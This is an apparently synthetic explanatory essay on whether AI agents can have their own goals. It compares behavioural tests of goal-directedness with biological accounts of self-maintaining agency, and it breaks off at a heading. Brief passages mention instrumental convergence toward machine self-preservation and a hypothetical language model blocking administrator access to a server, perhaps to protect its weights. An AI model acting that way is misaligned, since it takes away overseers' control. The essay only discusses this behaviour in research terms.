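# Artificial agents with their own goals, and whether they could coexist with biological life

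## The question and its basic terms

An agent, in the broadest sense, is a system that acts on its surroundings to pursue goals. People and most other animals are agents. Engineers have described some machines in similar terms since the 1940s, and the software industry now sells "AI agents", programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. These products have made some older philosophical questions more practical. Could a machine have goals that nobody gave it? Could it sustain itself? Could such machines and biological life coexist in the long term?

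Four questions tend to run together here, and they need separate answers:

1. What makes something an agent, in living things and in machines?
2. Will AI systems come to have goals of their own?
3. Could AI systems keep themselves going without people?
4. Could such systems and living things last together?

An agent need not have goals of its own. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, count a thermostat as an agent, although a person sets its target temperature. A system that does have its own goals may still depend on someone else to survive. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, describes "autonomous" agents whose goals are self-generated or wholly handed over to them, but who still have an owner who keeps them running and can shut them down. A program that learns a game by playing against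 itself is autonomous in this sense, and it stops when its owner switches off the computer.

Persistence also differs from coexistence, because many species thrive alone in a habitat where a competitor would drive them out. Coexistence does not require independence, since AI systems that rely on people for electricity and repairs could still last as long as people do.

A no does not carry forward either. Franklin and Graesser list computer viruses among software agents, and they note that a user may be unable to call back a program that moves between machines on the internet. A virus can go on spreading long after its author has lost interest, with no goals beyond those its author wrote into it. (It still needs computers that people power and repair, so "unaided" would be a stretch.)

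### What an AI agent consists of

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It makes these predictions with an artificial neural network, a very large set of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run as many copies of the model as the hardware allows.

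Training is the process that sets the weights. A computer repeatedly runs the network on a large body of text, measures how far its predictions miss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, points out that this process uses fairly generic learning algorithms and a great deal of data, with no explicit rules for the task. As a result, nobody can look up in the code what a trained model will do.

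In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way by playing against itself. Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models. According to Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), OpenAI made ChatGPT by taking a model that had already learned to predict text and adapting it to conversation with supervised learning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning in which the reward came from human feedback.

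An AI agent consists of a language model running in a loop with tools. The surrounding software gives the model an instruction, and the model writes a command, such as one to search the web or run some code. The software carries out the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical work on such systems, places the language model at the "cognitive core", with software around it that adds observing, reflecting and planning. Ferreira notes that current agents can revise their plans and check their progress. They continue until they judge the task complete. Most still start only when something external triggers them, such as a request or a schedule.

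Calling these systems "agents" does not settle whether they have agency. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reserves "agentic" for software inspired by agency, including language-model agents, and "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce themselves. So far, only living things are agential. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle object to the industry's talk of "increasing agency" and dispute the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual system.

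### Kinds of goal

The phrase "goals of their own" is ambiguous, and a good deal of the disagreement about AI turns on it. Four terms help.

- An assigned goal is one that a designer or user gives to a system. The passenger in a driverless taxi assigns it a destination.
- A learned goal is one that training produced in a system, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a programmer trains a robot to find the exits of mazes, and every exit in the training mazes happens to have a green door. The robot may come out of training with a tendency to head for green doors. Nobody asked for that, and nobody will notice until the robot meets a maze where the green door leads to a cupboard.
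- An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The taxi changes lanes in order to turn left, and turns left in order to reach the destination.
- An intrinsic goal arises from what a system needs in order to go on existing. A bacterium needs nutrients or it dies, and it swims towards them.

The categories overlap, because "instrumental" describes what a goal is for and the other terms describe where it comes from. A goal can be both learned and instrumental.

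According to Chai and Railton, humans currently specify most of the end goals of AI systems, while the systems are free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. Without that freedom they would be useless, like a taxi service whose riders had to spell out every manoeuvre. Natural agents also revise their end goals, and Chai and Railton see nothing in the general idea of agency that requires goals to come from outside the agent.

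Wong reports a strict test for whether a goal, including a learned one, is a system's own. The test comes from a biologically inspired tradition that grew out of work on autopoiesis, a living system's continuous production of its own parts and boundary. In that tradition, an organism's goals belong to it because pursuing them helps keep it alive. The taxi's destination fails this test no matter how skillfully the taxi gets there, and so does the robot's attraction to green doors. But Wong also allows that reinforcement learning would appear to give a system its own goals "in some sense", since the algorithm shapes outputs according to the reward they bring.

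Experiments on trained models can show whether AI systems have goals of their own if an unintended learned goal is enough. If only intrinsic goals count, experiments on a chatbot's preferences cannot answer the question, and researchers would need to look for a system whose existence depends on its own activity. The instrumental convergence argument holds that systems with very different end goals would all have reason to stay in operation. A machine might then protect itself without having any intrinsic goal, and in practice its behavior could look much the same as that of a machine that had one.

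### From feedback to "its own agenda"

The idea of a machine with a purpose became respectable in the 1940s through cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. One of its founding texts, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, grew out of wartime work by Wiener and Bigelow on a device to predict the paths of enemy aircraft, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, and held that such behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the system's error along the way. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because its movement tends towards no final state. Later textbooks built the whole field of AI around agents. Russell and Norvig's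 standard text, which Wong quotes, defines AI as "the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions", a percept being whatever the sensors take in. Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence* lists worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, companies and countries as agents. By the mid-1990s, when "software agents" were in fashion, Franklin and Graesser worried that such definitions excluded nothing. If receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every computer program is an agent.

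Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent more strictly, as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and whose actions affect what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally change its next input, and it runs once and then waits until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker is typically not an agent, but one that watches a person type and corrects errors as they appear might be. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its environment, so a robot with only visual sensors stops being one in the dark.

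Franklin and Graesser use the phrase "its own agenda" broadly. The agenda can come from evolved drives, as in animals, or from goals that another agent designed in. An assigned goal, in the vocabulary above, is therefore enough, which is why the thermostat qualifies. They admitted that their class was probably too large to be useful without further restrictions.

### Six test cases

Definitions of agency are easiest to compare by applying them to examples, such as a thermostat and a bacterium. Both sense very little and respond in simple ways, and Franklin and Graesser count both as agents. Anyone who counts only the bacterium probably considers self-maintenance essential to agency, since the bacterium builds and repairs itself and the thermostat does not. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) use a stricter definition that excludes both. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, they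 require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the consequences of alternative actions, and reliably take the best one. They chose this definition to study deliberation like our own, and do not claim it is the only correct one.

Chai and Railton give a second pair of examples. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor itself. A "smart" robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of a room by moving around at random, periodically checks the floor for dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both are agents of a limited sort. A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path as the larva, but it would not be using information and energy to get anywhere. A vacuum cleaner that merely turns when it bumps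 into a chair is a simple reflex agent, like the thermostat, in the classification that Adlam and colleagues take from Russell and Norvig, whereas one that keeps track of where it has already cleaned has a rudimentary internal model.

A company is a stranger case, since its parts are themselves agents. Chai and Railton accept that an organised group can have agency in its own right. But Franklin and Graesser deny that a set of scheduling programs that come together to arrange one meeting and then disperse is an agent, because the set does not persist. A company persists, often through a complete change of staff, so their objection does not seem to apply to it.

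A language model's weights do nothing on their own. A model that answers one question and stops looks rather like the payroll program. If the same model is given tools and run in a loop where it edits files, receives the results and continues, it appears to meet every condition that Franklin and Graesser set, at least while the task lasts. It can also plan far better than a sponge larva. Yet Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, conclude that a language model fails the conditions for autonomous agency because, unlike the larva, it is not the product of its own activity.

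There is some dispute about agency in living things too. *Biological agency*, a critique of recent work in evolutionary biology, rejects the claim that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain the agency of organisms.

### Two distinctions from Wong

Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Wong separates the problem of agenthood, which is whether a system can act at all, from the problem of action, which is whether the system did something or it merely happened to the system. A person who raises a hand to greet a friend is performing an action. If the hand rises because an experimenter has applied a magnetic pulse to the person's brain, the person is still an agent, but the movement is not an action.

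Wong observes that philosophers have worked almost entirely on the problem of action because their examples were healthy adult humans, whose status as agents nobody doubted. The status of AI systems is in doubt, and asking whether a program's deletion of a file was an action already assumes that the program can act. Wong concedes that agenthood cannot be decided entirely on its own, since we need some idea of which of the system's behaviours would be actions if it were an agent.

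Wong also distinguishes approaches by the evidence they use. An architectural approach relies on a system's internal organisation. Wong includes here philosophers who require a capacity for reasons, physiologists who require central control of the body, and theorists who require something like metabolism. A behavioural approach relies on what the system does, as a field biologist must when studying a new species that cannot be dissected. Rosenblueth and colleagues made much the same distinction in 1943, between "behavioristic" study of inputs and outputs and "functional" study of inner structure. They thought that behavioural analysis could treat machines and organisms alike, while functional study revealed deep differences between them.

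Judging agency by architecture risks chauvinism, because the list of acceptable architectures comes from agents we already know. When people judge by behaviour, they can attribute agency too readily. A 1944 experiment found that people readily attribute it even to geometric shapes moving in two dimensions. Yet a system that does well on a stricter behavioural test may still not convince people that it is an agent. In one study that Wong cites, participants judged the language model GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans, but researchers remained unconvinced that such systems are agents.

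Wong wants behavioural and architectural evidence used together, but thinks investigators would "surely" stop attributing agency to a system if they found no plausible internal basis for it, even if the system had met strict behavioural criteria. A committed behaviourist could reject this. The claim also fits poorly with Wong's own warning about chauvinism, because nobody has yet shown which architectures cannot support agency, and without that it is hard to know when a search for an internal basis has failed.

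## Agency defined by behaviour that a goal predicts

The best-known behavioural account of agency comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*. Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. The physical stance means applying the laws of physics to the system's material make-up. The design stance means assuming that the system will do what its designer built it to do. The intentional stance means treating the system as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will act on them rationally. On this account, a system is an agent if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour better than the other two do.

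*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) retells Dennett's example of a chess program. An opponent could in principle predict the program's next move by tracing what happens in its circuits, but it is far more practical to treat the program as if it "wants" to protect its queen and "believes" that a bishop is threatening it. Dennett offered this as a strategy for prediction, and it can be used without deciding whether the program really wants anything. The strategy gains nothing for a falling stone. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that saying the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, and that Newton's laws already predict the whole path.

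Dennett's account leaves open how much better the prediction has to be, and which alternatives it should be compared with. Since 2018, researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and their collaborators have tried to turn the idea into something that can be calculated or tested.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues compare two descriptions of the same system. A device description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly picks the best available move towards it. The observer starts by giving the two kinds of description equal probability, watches what the system does, and updates by Bayes' rule:

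P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) ÷ [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

Suppose a dot on a grid makes ten moves, all along the only shortest path to a red square. An agent trying to reach the square would make each of these moves with probability 0.8, with the other 0.2 allowing for mistakes. A device that moves at random would choose each of the four directions with probability 0.25. The probability of all ten moves is therefore 0.8¹⁰ (about 0.107) for the agent and 0.25¹⁰ (about one in a million) for the random device, so the moves favour the agent hypothesis by about 110,000 to 1.

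Random movement is an easy hypothesis to beat, but a device that follows this particular route with the same 80% reliability fits the ten moves exactly as well as the agent does. Watching the same trip again would not distinguish them, so the observer has to move the red square. The agent hypothesis then predicts that the dot will change course, while the fixed-route hypothesis predicts the old path. If the device's errors are split equally among the other three directions, each move that leaves the old route for the new target favours the agent hypothesis by 12 to 1, and four such moves favour it by about 20,000 to 1.

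An observer also needs a reason to single out that route. There are just over a million routes of ten moves (4¹⁰), and an observer who thinks them all equally likely predicts the moves no better than one who assumes random movement. A route with a short description, such as "always go right", is more plausible from the start. In the general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues therefore halve a device's starting weight for each extra bit in its description.

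They tested a simpler version on a triangle moving around a walled grid with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible devices were the more than 10¹⁴ rules that choose a move based on the last move and the type of cell in front. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the test strongly favoured the device description, although someone watching it follow the walls might say it "wants" to avoid them. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the test favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. The test also favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident.

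On one trajectory, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The calculation favoured describing the triangle as a device if agents could have only one goal, but as an agent if they could switch goals. The result therefore depended on which kinds of agent the observer had thought to include.

The experimenters could choose the triangle's moves themselves. In that case, any goal was theirs, and the triangle was more like a puppet than an agent. The method cannot detect this because its only evidence is the triangle's trajectory.

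### What if the heater cooled the room?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that a method which considers only what a system actually does may misclassify an object as an agent when it serves a goal by chance. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They also note that when a system has only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that naming a goal cannot shorten it.

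"Discovering Agents" defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (the rule by which they choose actions) if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

The simplest example in the paper is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only three times out of four. An experimenter swaps the probabilities and lets the mouse learn of the change over repeated trials. If the mouse starts going left, it passes the test.

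Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat together with its design process is an agent, while the thermostat alone is not. Suppose a thermostat switches a heater on whenever the room is below 20°C, and someone replaces the heater with a machine that cools. At 18°C the thermostat switches the machine on, the room gets colder, and the machine stays on. The thermostat keeps following the same rule even though doing so now defeats its purpose. But if the designers had known that the machine would cool, they would probably have built the thermostat differently.

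They reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, so the system that includes training is an agent. The finished policy is frozen and generally is not an agent. It is unclear how far this applies to language models, because a model with fixed weights can still change what it does after reading that one of its tools now works differently.

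The test can also distinguish an instrumental goal from the goal it serves. The mouse cares where it stands only because that affects whether it gets cheese. If the experimenter removes this effect, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice.

The method requires experiments, and the system being tested needs some way to find out what has changed. This is easy with a person, who can be told, and harder with a mouse. The proof that the method finds the right agents also assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change, which no real animal does. The method can also miscount agents, because it treats a robot and a human as a single agent when they share exactly the same goal.

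### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, go back to prediction and ask how much a goal improves it. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate goal and express it as a utility function, a number for each outcome. A mouse might get +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it.
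2. Work out what a system with that goal would do at every level of competence. In a single decision, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the system acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably.
3. Find the value of β that best predicts what the system really does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a random guess, measuring both accuracies by the average logarithm of the probability given to the action taken.

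Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best value of β is ln 2, which makes the predicted probability of going towards the cheese 0.8. The score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 (ln 2), the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because fleeing the cheese every time is no more likely to be an accident than finding it every time, but they note that one could make such scores negative.

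The score is zero when the system cannot affect the outcome. Otherwise, the maximum score rises with the number of decisions and the number of options in each, because a larger problem provides more evidence. The score is in effect the logarithm of the odds in favour of a goal over random behaviour, much like the odds for the dot on the grid.

If the goal is unknown, a computer can search a whole class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff to avoid and a wind that sometimes pushes the system off course. Both scores fell as they made the behaviour more random. When they enlarged the target area instead, the score for the official goal fell because success by luck had become more likely. The score from the search stayed high because the best policy was to head for the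 nearest target squares, which looked like strong pursuit of those squares in particular.

A high MEG score means that some goal predicts a system's behaviour well, but that goal may not be the system's true one, because a narrower goal may predict the behaviour even better. MEG can also fail to distinguish means from ends. If a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it will score at least as high for controlling tomorrow as for controlling next week.

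### Does the answer depend on the observer?

MEG depends heavily on which outcomes the observer chooses to measure. Kenton and colleagues say their own test has a similar dependence. If the observer's model includes the mouse's position but not the cheese, the test will identify the position as what the mouse wants. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the problem is general, and that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a "reference frame".

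They start from a definition with four conditions, and argue that each one needs a decision that the system itself does not settle.

- **An agent has a boundary.** A person using a stick might end at the hand or at the tip of the stick.
- **An agent is the source of its own actions.** A bird flaps its wings, whereas a wall that falls over when a wrecking ball hits it has not done anything. To apply this condition to a causal model, an observer has to pick the variables, and for some systems one reasonable choice reveals an agent and another does not.
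- **An agent has a goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°C" perfectly. A rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling these out as meaningless takes some further principle, such as Dennett's test of usefulness.
- **An agent adapts.** A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, which looks like adaptation, but it always gives the same output for the same input, which does not.

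Abel and colleagues describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. But the examples do show that people can agree on every fact about a thermostat and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues change their answer when they include the thermostat's designers in the system.

It is less clear that the choice of frame is arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues say. The claim about the source of action is only that *some* cases get different answers under two plausible frames, so there may be others, such as a healthy adult, where every plausible frame gives the same answer. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but that doesn't prevent speed limits from being enforced. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain, which would bring the account back to Dennett.

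Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Some of their objections to MEG are weak. For example, they ask what happens when there is no cheese in the maze, so that wandering is as good a way to look for it as any other. MEG gives every mouse in that maze a score of zero, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and zero seems right.

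Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and all of these predict the same path through the maze. An experimenter can separate them by offering a different cheese, or by feeding the mouse first, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. They also discuss a language model that blocks administrator access to a server. By the same reasoning, the model might be protecting its weights or merely trying to finish a task without interruption.

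### Thermostats and lookup tables

Critics often complain that behavioural definitions count thermostats as agents too easily, and the complaint is fair for MEG. In a room that is too cold as often as it is too warm, a working thermostat faces the same kind of choice as the mouse with the cheese, and the same arithmetic gives it the maximum score of 0.69. The simplicity of the choice doesn't keep the thermostat's total score low, because scores add up over decisions and a thermostat makes many decisions in a winter.

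MEG compares a goal with random behaviour, but hardly anyone thinks thermostats behave at random. Orseau and colleagues instead compare a goal with a mechanical rule. For a thermostat, "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room close to the setting", so neither description has much of an advantage, and they describe the thermostat as on a knife edge between the two. Dennett called it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent unless its designers are included in the system, so their behavioural definition suits anyone who finds it absurd to call a thermostat an agent. If the objection is that a thermostat has no stake in the temperature, no test of behaviour will answer it, and a definition based on self-maintenance may fit better.

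The lookup-table objection concerns a machine that only looks up what to do in an enormous table, which has an entry for every possible series of inputs. If someone filled in the table by copying an agent's responses, the machine would behave exactly as the agent does. It would therefore also count as an agent under a behavioural test, even though it does no reasoning.

Adlam and colleagues argue that such a table would be infeasible in any complex setting, because it would need a separate entry for every variation in the circumstances. Even a system that sees only one of six kinds of cell at each step has about 8 × 10³⁸ possible series of inputs after 50 steps. Adlam and colleagues also cite proofs by Richens and others that any system able to carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect contain an accurate predictive model of its environment, however the system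 was made. If so, good performance across a wide enough range of tasks is evidence about a system's internal structure as well as its behaviour.

But a table that nobody could build is still a counterexample in principle, because the objection is about what agency is. Orseau and colleagues answer more directly by accepting that such a table would count as an agent. They discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which can play well by reacting to the current position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal of its behaviour. On Dennett's account, that is enough to make the network an agent, and a table that played equally well would qualify for the same reason.

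How strongly a system qualifies as an agent depends on how the observer weighs different descriptions of it. If only length counts, the agent description can have only a limited advantage, because an agent can always be redescribed, at a fixed extra length, as a device that computes the best move towards a goal. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting computing time as well, but they warn that almost everything might then look like an agent unless the observer also penalises agent descriptions.

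The causal test cannot exclude the table on behaviour alone, even though the table is fixed and its maker did the adapting. The table covers *every* series of inputs, including those in which the heater starts to cool the room, so it would have a suitable response ready. From the outside, this would look just like adapting. Anyone who still refuses to call the table an agent is relying on something other than behaviour, such as how the machine works inside or where its responses came from.

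### Measuring language models

MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model's goal-directedness on the text it produces, because any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions if the observer allows complicated enough goals. The tests have to measure outcomes outside the system, such as whether a program runs or which files have changed.

A model may also do poorly at a task because it lacks the skill, even if it is pursuing the goal. To account for this, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, first measure a model's capabilities. They then estimate how well a model with those capabilities could do on a larger task, and compare that with how well it actually does. Across four tasks, most of the models they tested from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed.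 Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the result may not hold for current ones. The researchers also assigned the goals, so the study didn't test whether the models have preferences of their own.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language-model agent's moves in grid worlds with the best possible ones. The researchers then alter the environment, much like moving the red square on the grid, and add further goals. They also examine the model's internal representations, which takes the study beyond Dennett's approach. MacDermott and colleagues had suggested that this might help, because knowing what a network computes could show which goals will persist when circumstances change.

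Treating a model as if it had beliefs can also help to predict its behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether an observer who attributes beliefs to a model can predict its choices in new decision problems. For highly capable models, "belief" was a useful abstraction, and the probabilities the models stated when asked were relatively good measures of it. The decision problems cover only a small part of what people use language models for. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of deception and trust among AI agents, makes a similar case for goals. In its experiments, an observer who worked out from the first half of a run what an agent was trying to achieve could usually forecast the second half far better than one who did not.

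*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's account, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief predicts its behaviour. It explains why attributing beliefs can be harder with language models than with people or animals. A change in the surrounding text easily alters what a model appears to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A goal that predicts everything a model does in one conversation may therefore be useless for predicting what it does in the next.

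## Agency defined by self-maintenance in living things

One tradition in theoretical biology defines an agent as a system that keeps itself in existence through its own activity and regulates its interactions with its surroundings to do so. A bacterium fits this definition because it dies and falls apart if it stops taking in food, whereas a thermostat stays intact even if it stops keeping the room warm. On this definition, the evidence for agency is mainly the system's organisation, and only secondarily how well a goal predicts its behaviour.

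### How a cell makes itself

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self" and "making", in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system produces the parts that keep its production going. A living cell qualifies, but a car factory does not, because it produces cars rather than its own parts.

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, reduces the idea to a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell, with three reactions:

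1. A → B + W. Molecule A breaks down into B and a waste product, W.
2. B → C + M. B breaks down into C and M, a building block of the membrane.
3. C + F → 2A. C combines with a food molecule, F, to make two molecules of A.

One turn of this cycle uses up one A and one F and yields two As, one W and one M, so the protocell ends up with one more A than it started with. The M molecules form a membrane that surrounds the reactions and lets food in and waste out. The reactions replace the membrane as it decays, and the membrane keeps A, B and C from drifting apart, which would stop the reactions.

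The rates also have to match. If B yields M too slowly, the membrane disintegrates. If the membrane lets food in too fast, the protocell bursts, and if it lets food in too slowly, the cycle runs down.

Real cells do far more to maintain themselves. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé, 2024) describes how a cell adds fat molecules that loosen its membrane when it starts to harden, and different ones that firm it up when it gets too loose. Cells can store very little ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside them, yet the cells of a resting person use and remake about 1.7 kg of it an hour.

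### Closure of constraints

Circular processes are common in nature. Sea water evaporates, falls as rain and runs back to the sea, but the water cycle is not alive. Montévil and Mossio (2015) argue in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* that the theory of autopoiesis never makes clear how the circular process in a cell differs from processes like the water cycle.

Their answer depends on a distinction between processes and constraints. A process changes things or uses them up, while a constraint affects a process but stays the same while the process lasts. When a ball rolls down a sloping board, the rolling is a process and the board is a constraint. The board directs the ball, but the rolling doesn't produce or repair the board.

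An enzyme is a constraint on a chemical reaction, because it speeds up the reaction and comes out unchanged. Over a longer period the enzyme decays, and the cell has to build a new one. To do that, it needs other enzymes and an intact membrane, which also need replacing. Montévil and Mossio call this arrangement closure of constraints, in which each constraint depends on others in the set and together they maintain one another. Only this dependence forms a closed loop, since food and energy flow through the cell all the time. An engine has no such loop, because it does not use the work produced by the gas expanding in its cylinder to build new cylinders. The parts of a cell also soon break down when separated from the rest, unlike the parts of a computer.

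Closure also offers a way to define a part's function. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) argues that a part's function is what it contributes to the organisation that keeps the part itself in existence. The heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping maintains the body and the body maintains the heart. A heart that pumps badly is therefore failing at its function, whether or not anyone notices. The paper rejects the older cybernetic account of goals, which goes back to Rosenblueth and colleagues, partly because it also fits physical systems that merely settle into equilibrium, such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

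Kesić (2026) notes in *Unveiling Emergence and Holism in Biology* that autopoiesis has since developed into a broader theory of biological autonomy. In this theory, "autonomous" means self-producing and self-maintaining, which is a much stricter standard than Ferreira's use of the word for software that generates its own goals.

### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts from an everyday description of an agent as a system that does something by itself according to a goal or norm, and derives three conditions from it: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

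Individuality means that a system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. An organism produces its own boundary, whereas a desk, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues add that if every agent needed an observer to mark it out, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This argument shows at most that *some* agents must define themselves, and leaves open whether a self-defining observer could mark out others that do not.

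Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still acting. They also considered statistical measures of influence. Those would struggle to separate a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls, because gravity governs both descents and the difference lies in a split second at the edge. Their own proposal uses three equations:

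- dS/dt = F(S, E): the state of the system, S, changes in a way that depends on itself and on the environment, E.
- dE/dt = G(S, E): the environment likewise changes in a way that depends on both.
- Δp = H(S): for a limited time, the system changes p, which stands for some of the conditions under which the two affect each other.

The first two equations apply in the same way to system and environment, and the asymmetry comes from the last equation. The diver pushes off and so replaces an interaction with solid ground with one with air and water.

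Normativity means that the system's activity can succeed or fail by a standard that its own organisation generates. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, but they can't succeed or fail by such a standard, so they are not actions. A system's standard can also be met without the system acting. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets a need that the kitten's own body sets, but it is the cat that acts.

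In the full definition, an agent is a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The agent also adjusts its exchanges with the environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. Its norms come from its viability conditions, the limits it must stay within to keep existing.

### A bacterium, a candle flame and a thermostat

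A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets every condition. It is an individual because it builds and repairs itself, including its membrane. It swims by rotating long, thin filaments called flagella. Rotating them in one direction drives it forward, and rotating them in the other makes it tumble and change direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration is rising, so on average it moves towards the sugar. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it has no information about where it is, only about whether the concentration is rising or falling. The bacterium is therefore changing its own exchanges with the surrounding water, which satisfies the asymmetry condition. The sugar feeds the metabolism that keeps the bacterium alive, so swimming away from food is a failure by the bacterium's own standard.

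Barandiaran and colleagues chose a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism as an example of an agent. They are less sure whether reflex-like behaviour counts as agency when it helps the organism but operates independently of the rest of it. Their definition implies that the whole system has to be involved, and a part that follows a fixed rule looks rather like a small thermostat inside the cell.

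A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts the wax and turns it to vapour, and the burning vapour produces more heat. This gives the flame a rudimentary individuality, like the one Barandiaran finds in a tornado. But the flame fails the asymmetry condition, because it does not make its wick or wax and does not adjust its burning to avoid going out. Barandiaran notes that a tornado, similarly, can do nothing to survive a change in the weather.

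It is harder to say whether a flame has norms, because it ceases to exist outside certain limits. Barandiaran answers that the simplest self-sustaining physical patterns have only one part, the overall pattern, and one function, maintaining that pattern. They have no organisation in which different parts could work well or badly. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, describe the status of such systems as controversial.

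A thermostat fails on individuality. A factory made it, and its parts hold together whether or not it is working, or even switched on. It does seem to have a kind of asymmetry, since it turns the heater on and off. But Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition for the rest, because without an individual there is nothing for the activity or the norm to belong to. In any case, the 20°C setting is the norm of whoever turned the dial. (Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict on language models rests on similar grounds.)

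These conditions separate the bacterium from the thermostat more clearly than the behavioural tests did, but applying them still depends on an observer's judgement. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller often has to choose what counts as changing the conditions of an interaction and what counts as part of the interaction. Abel and colleagues' argument about reference frames therefore applies to asymmetry too.

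### From being able to die to having goals

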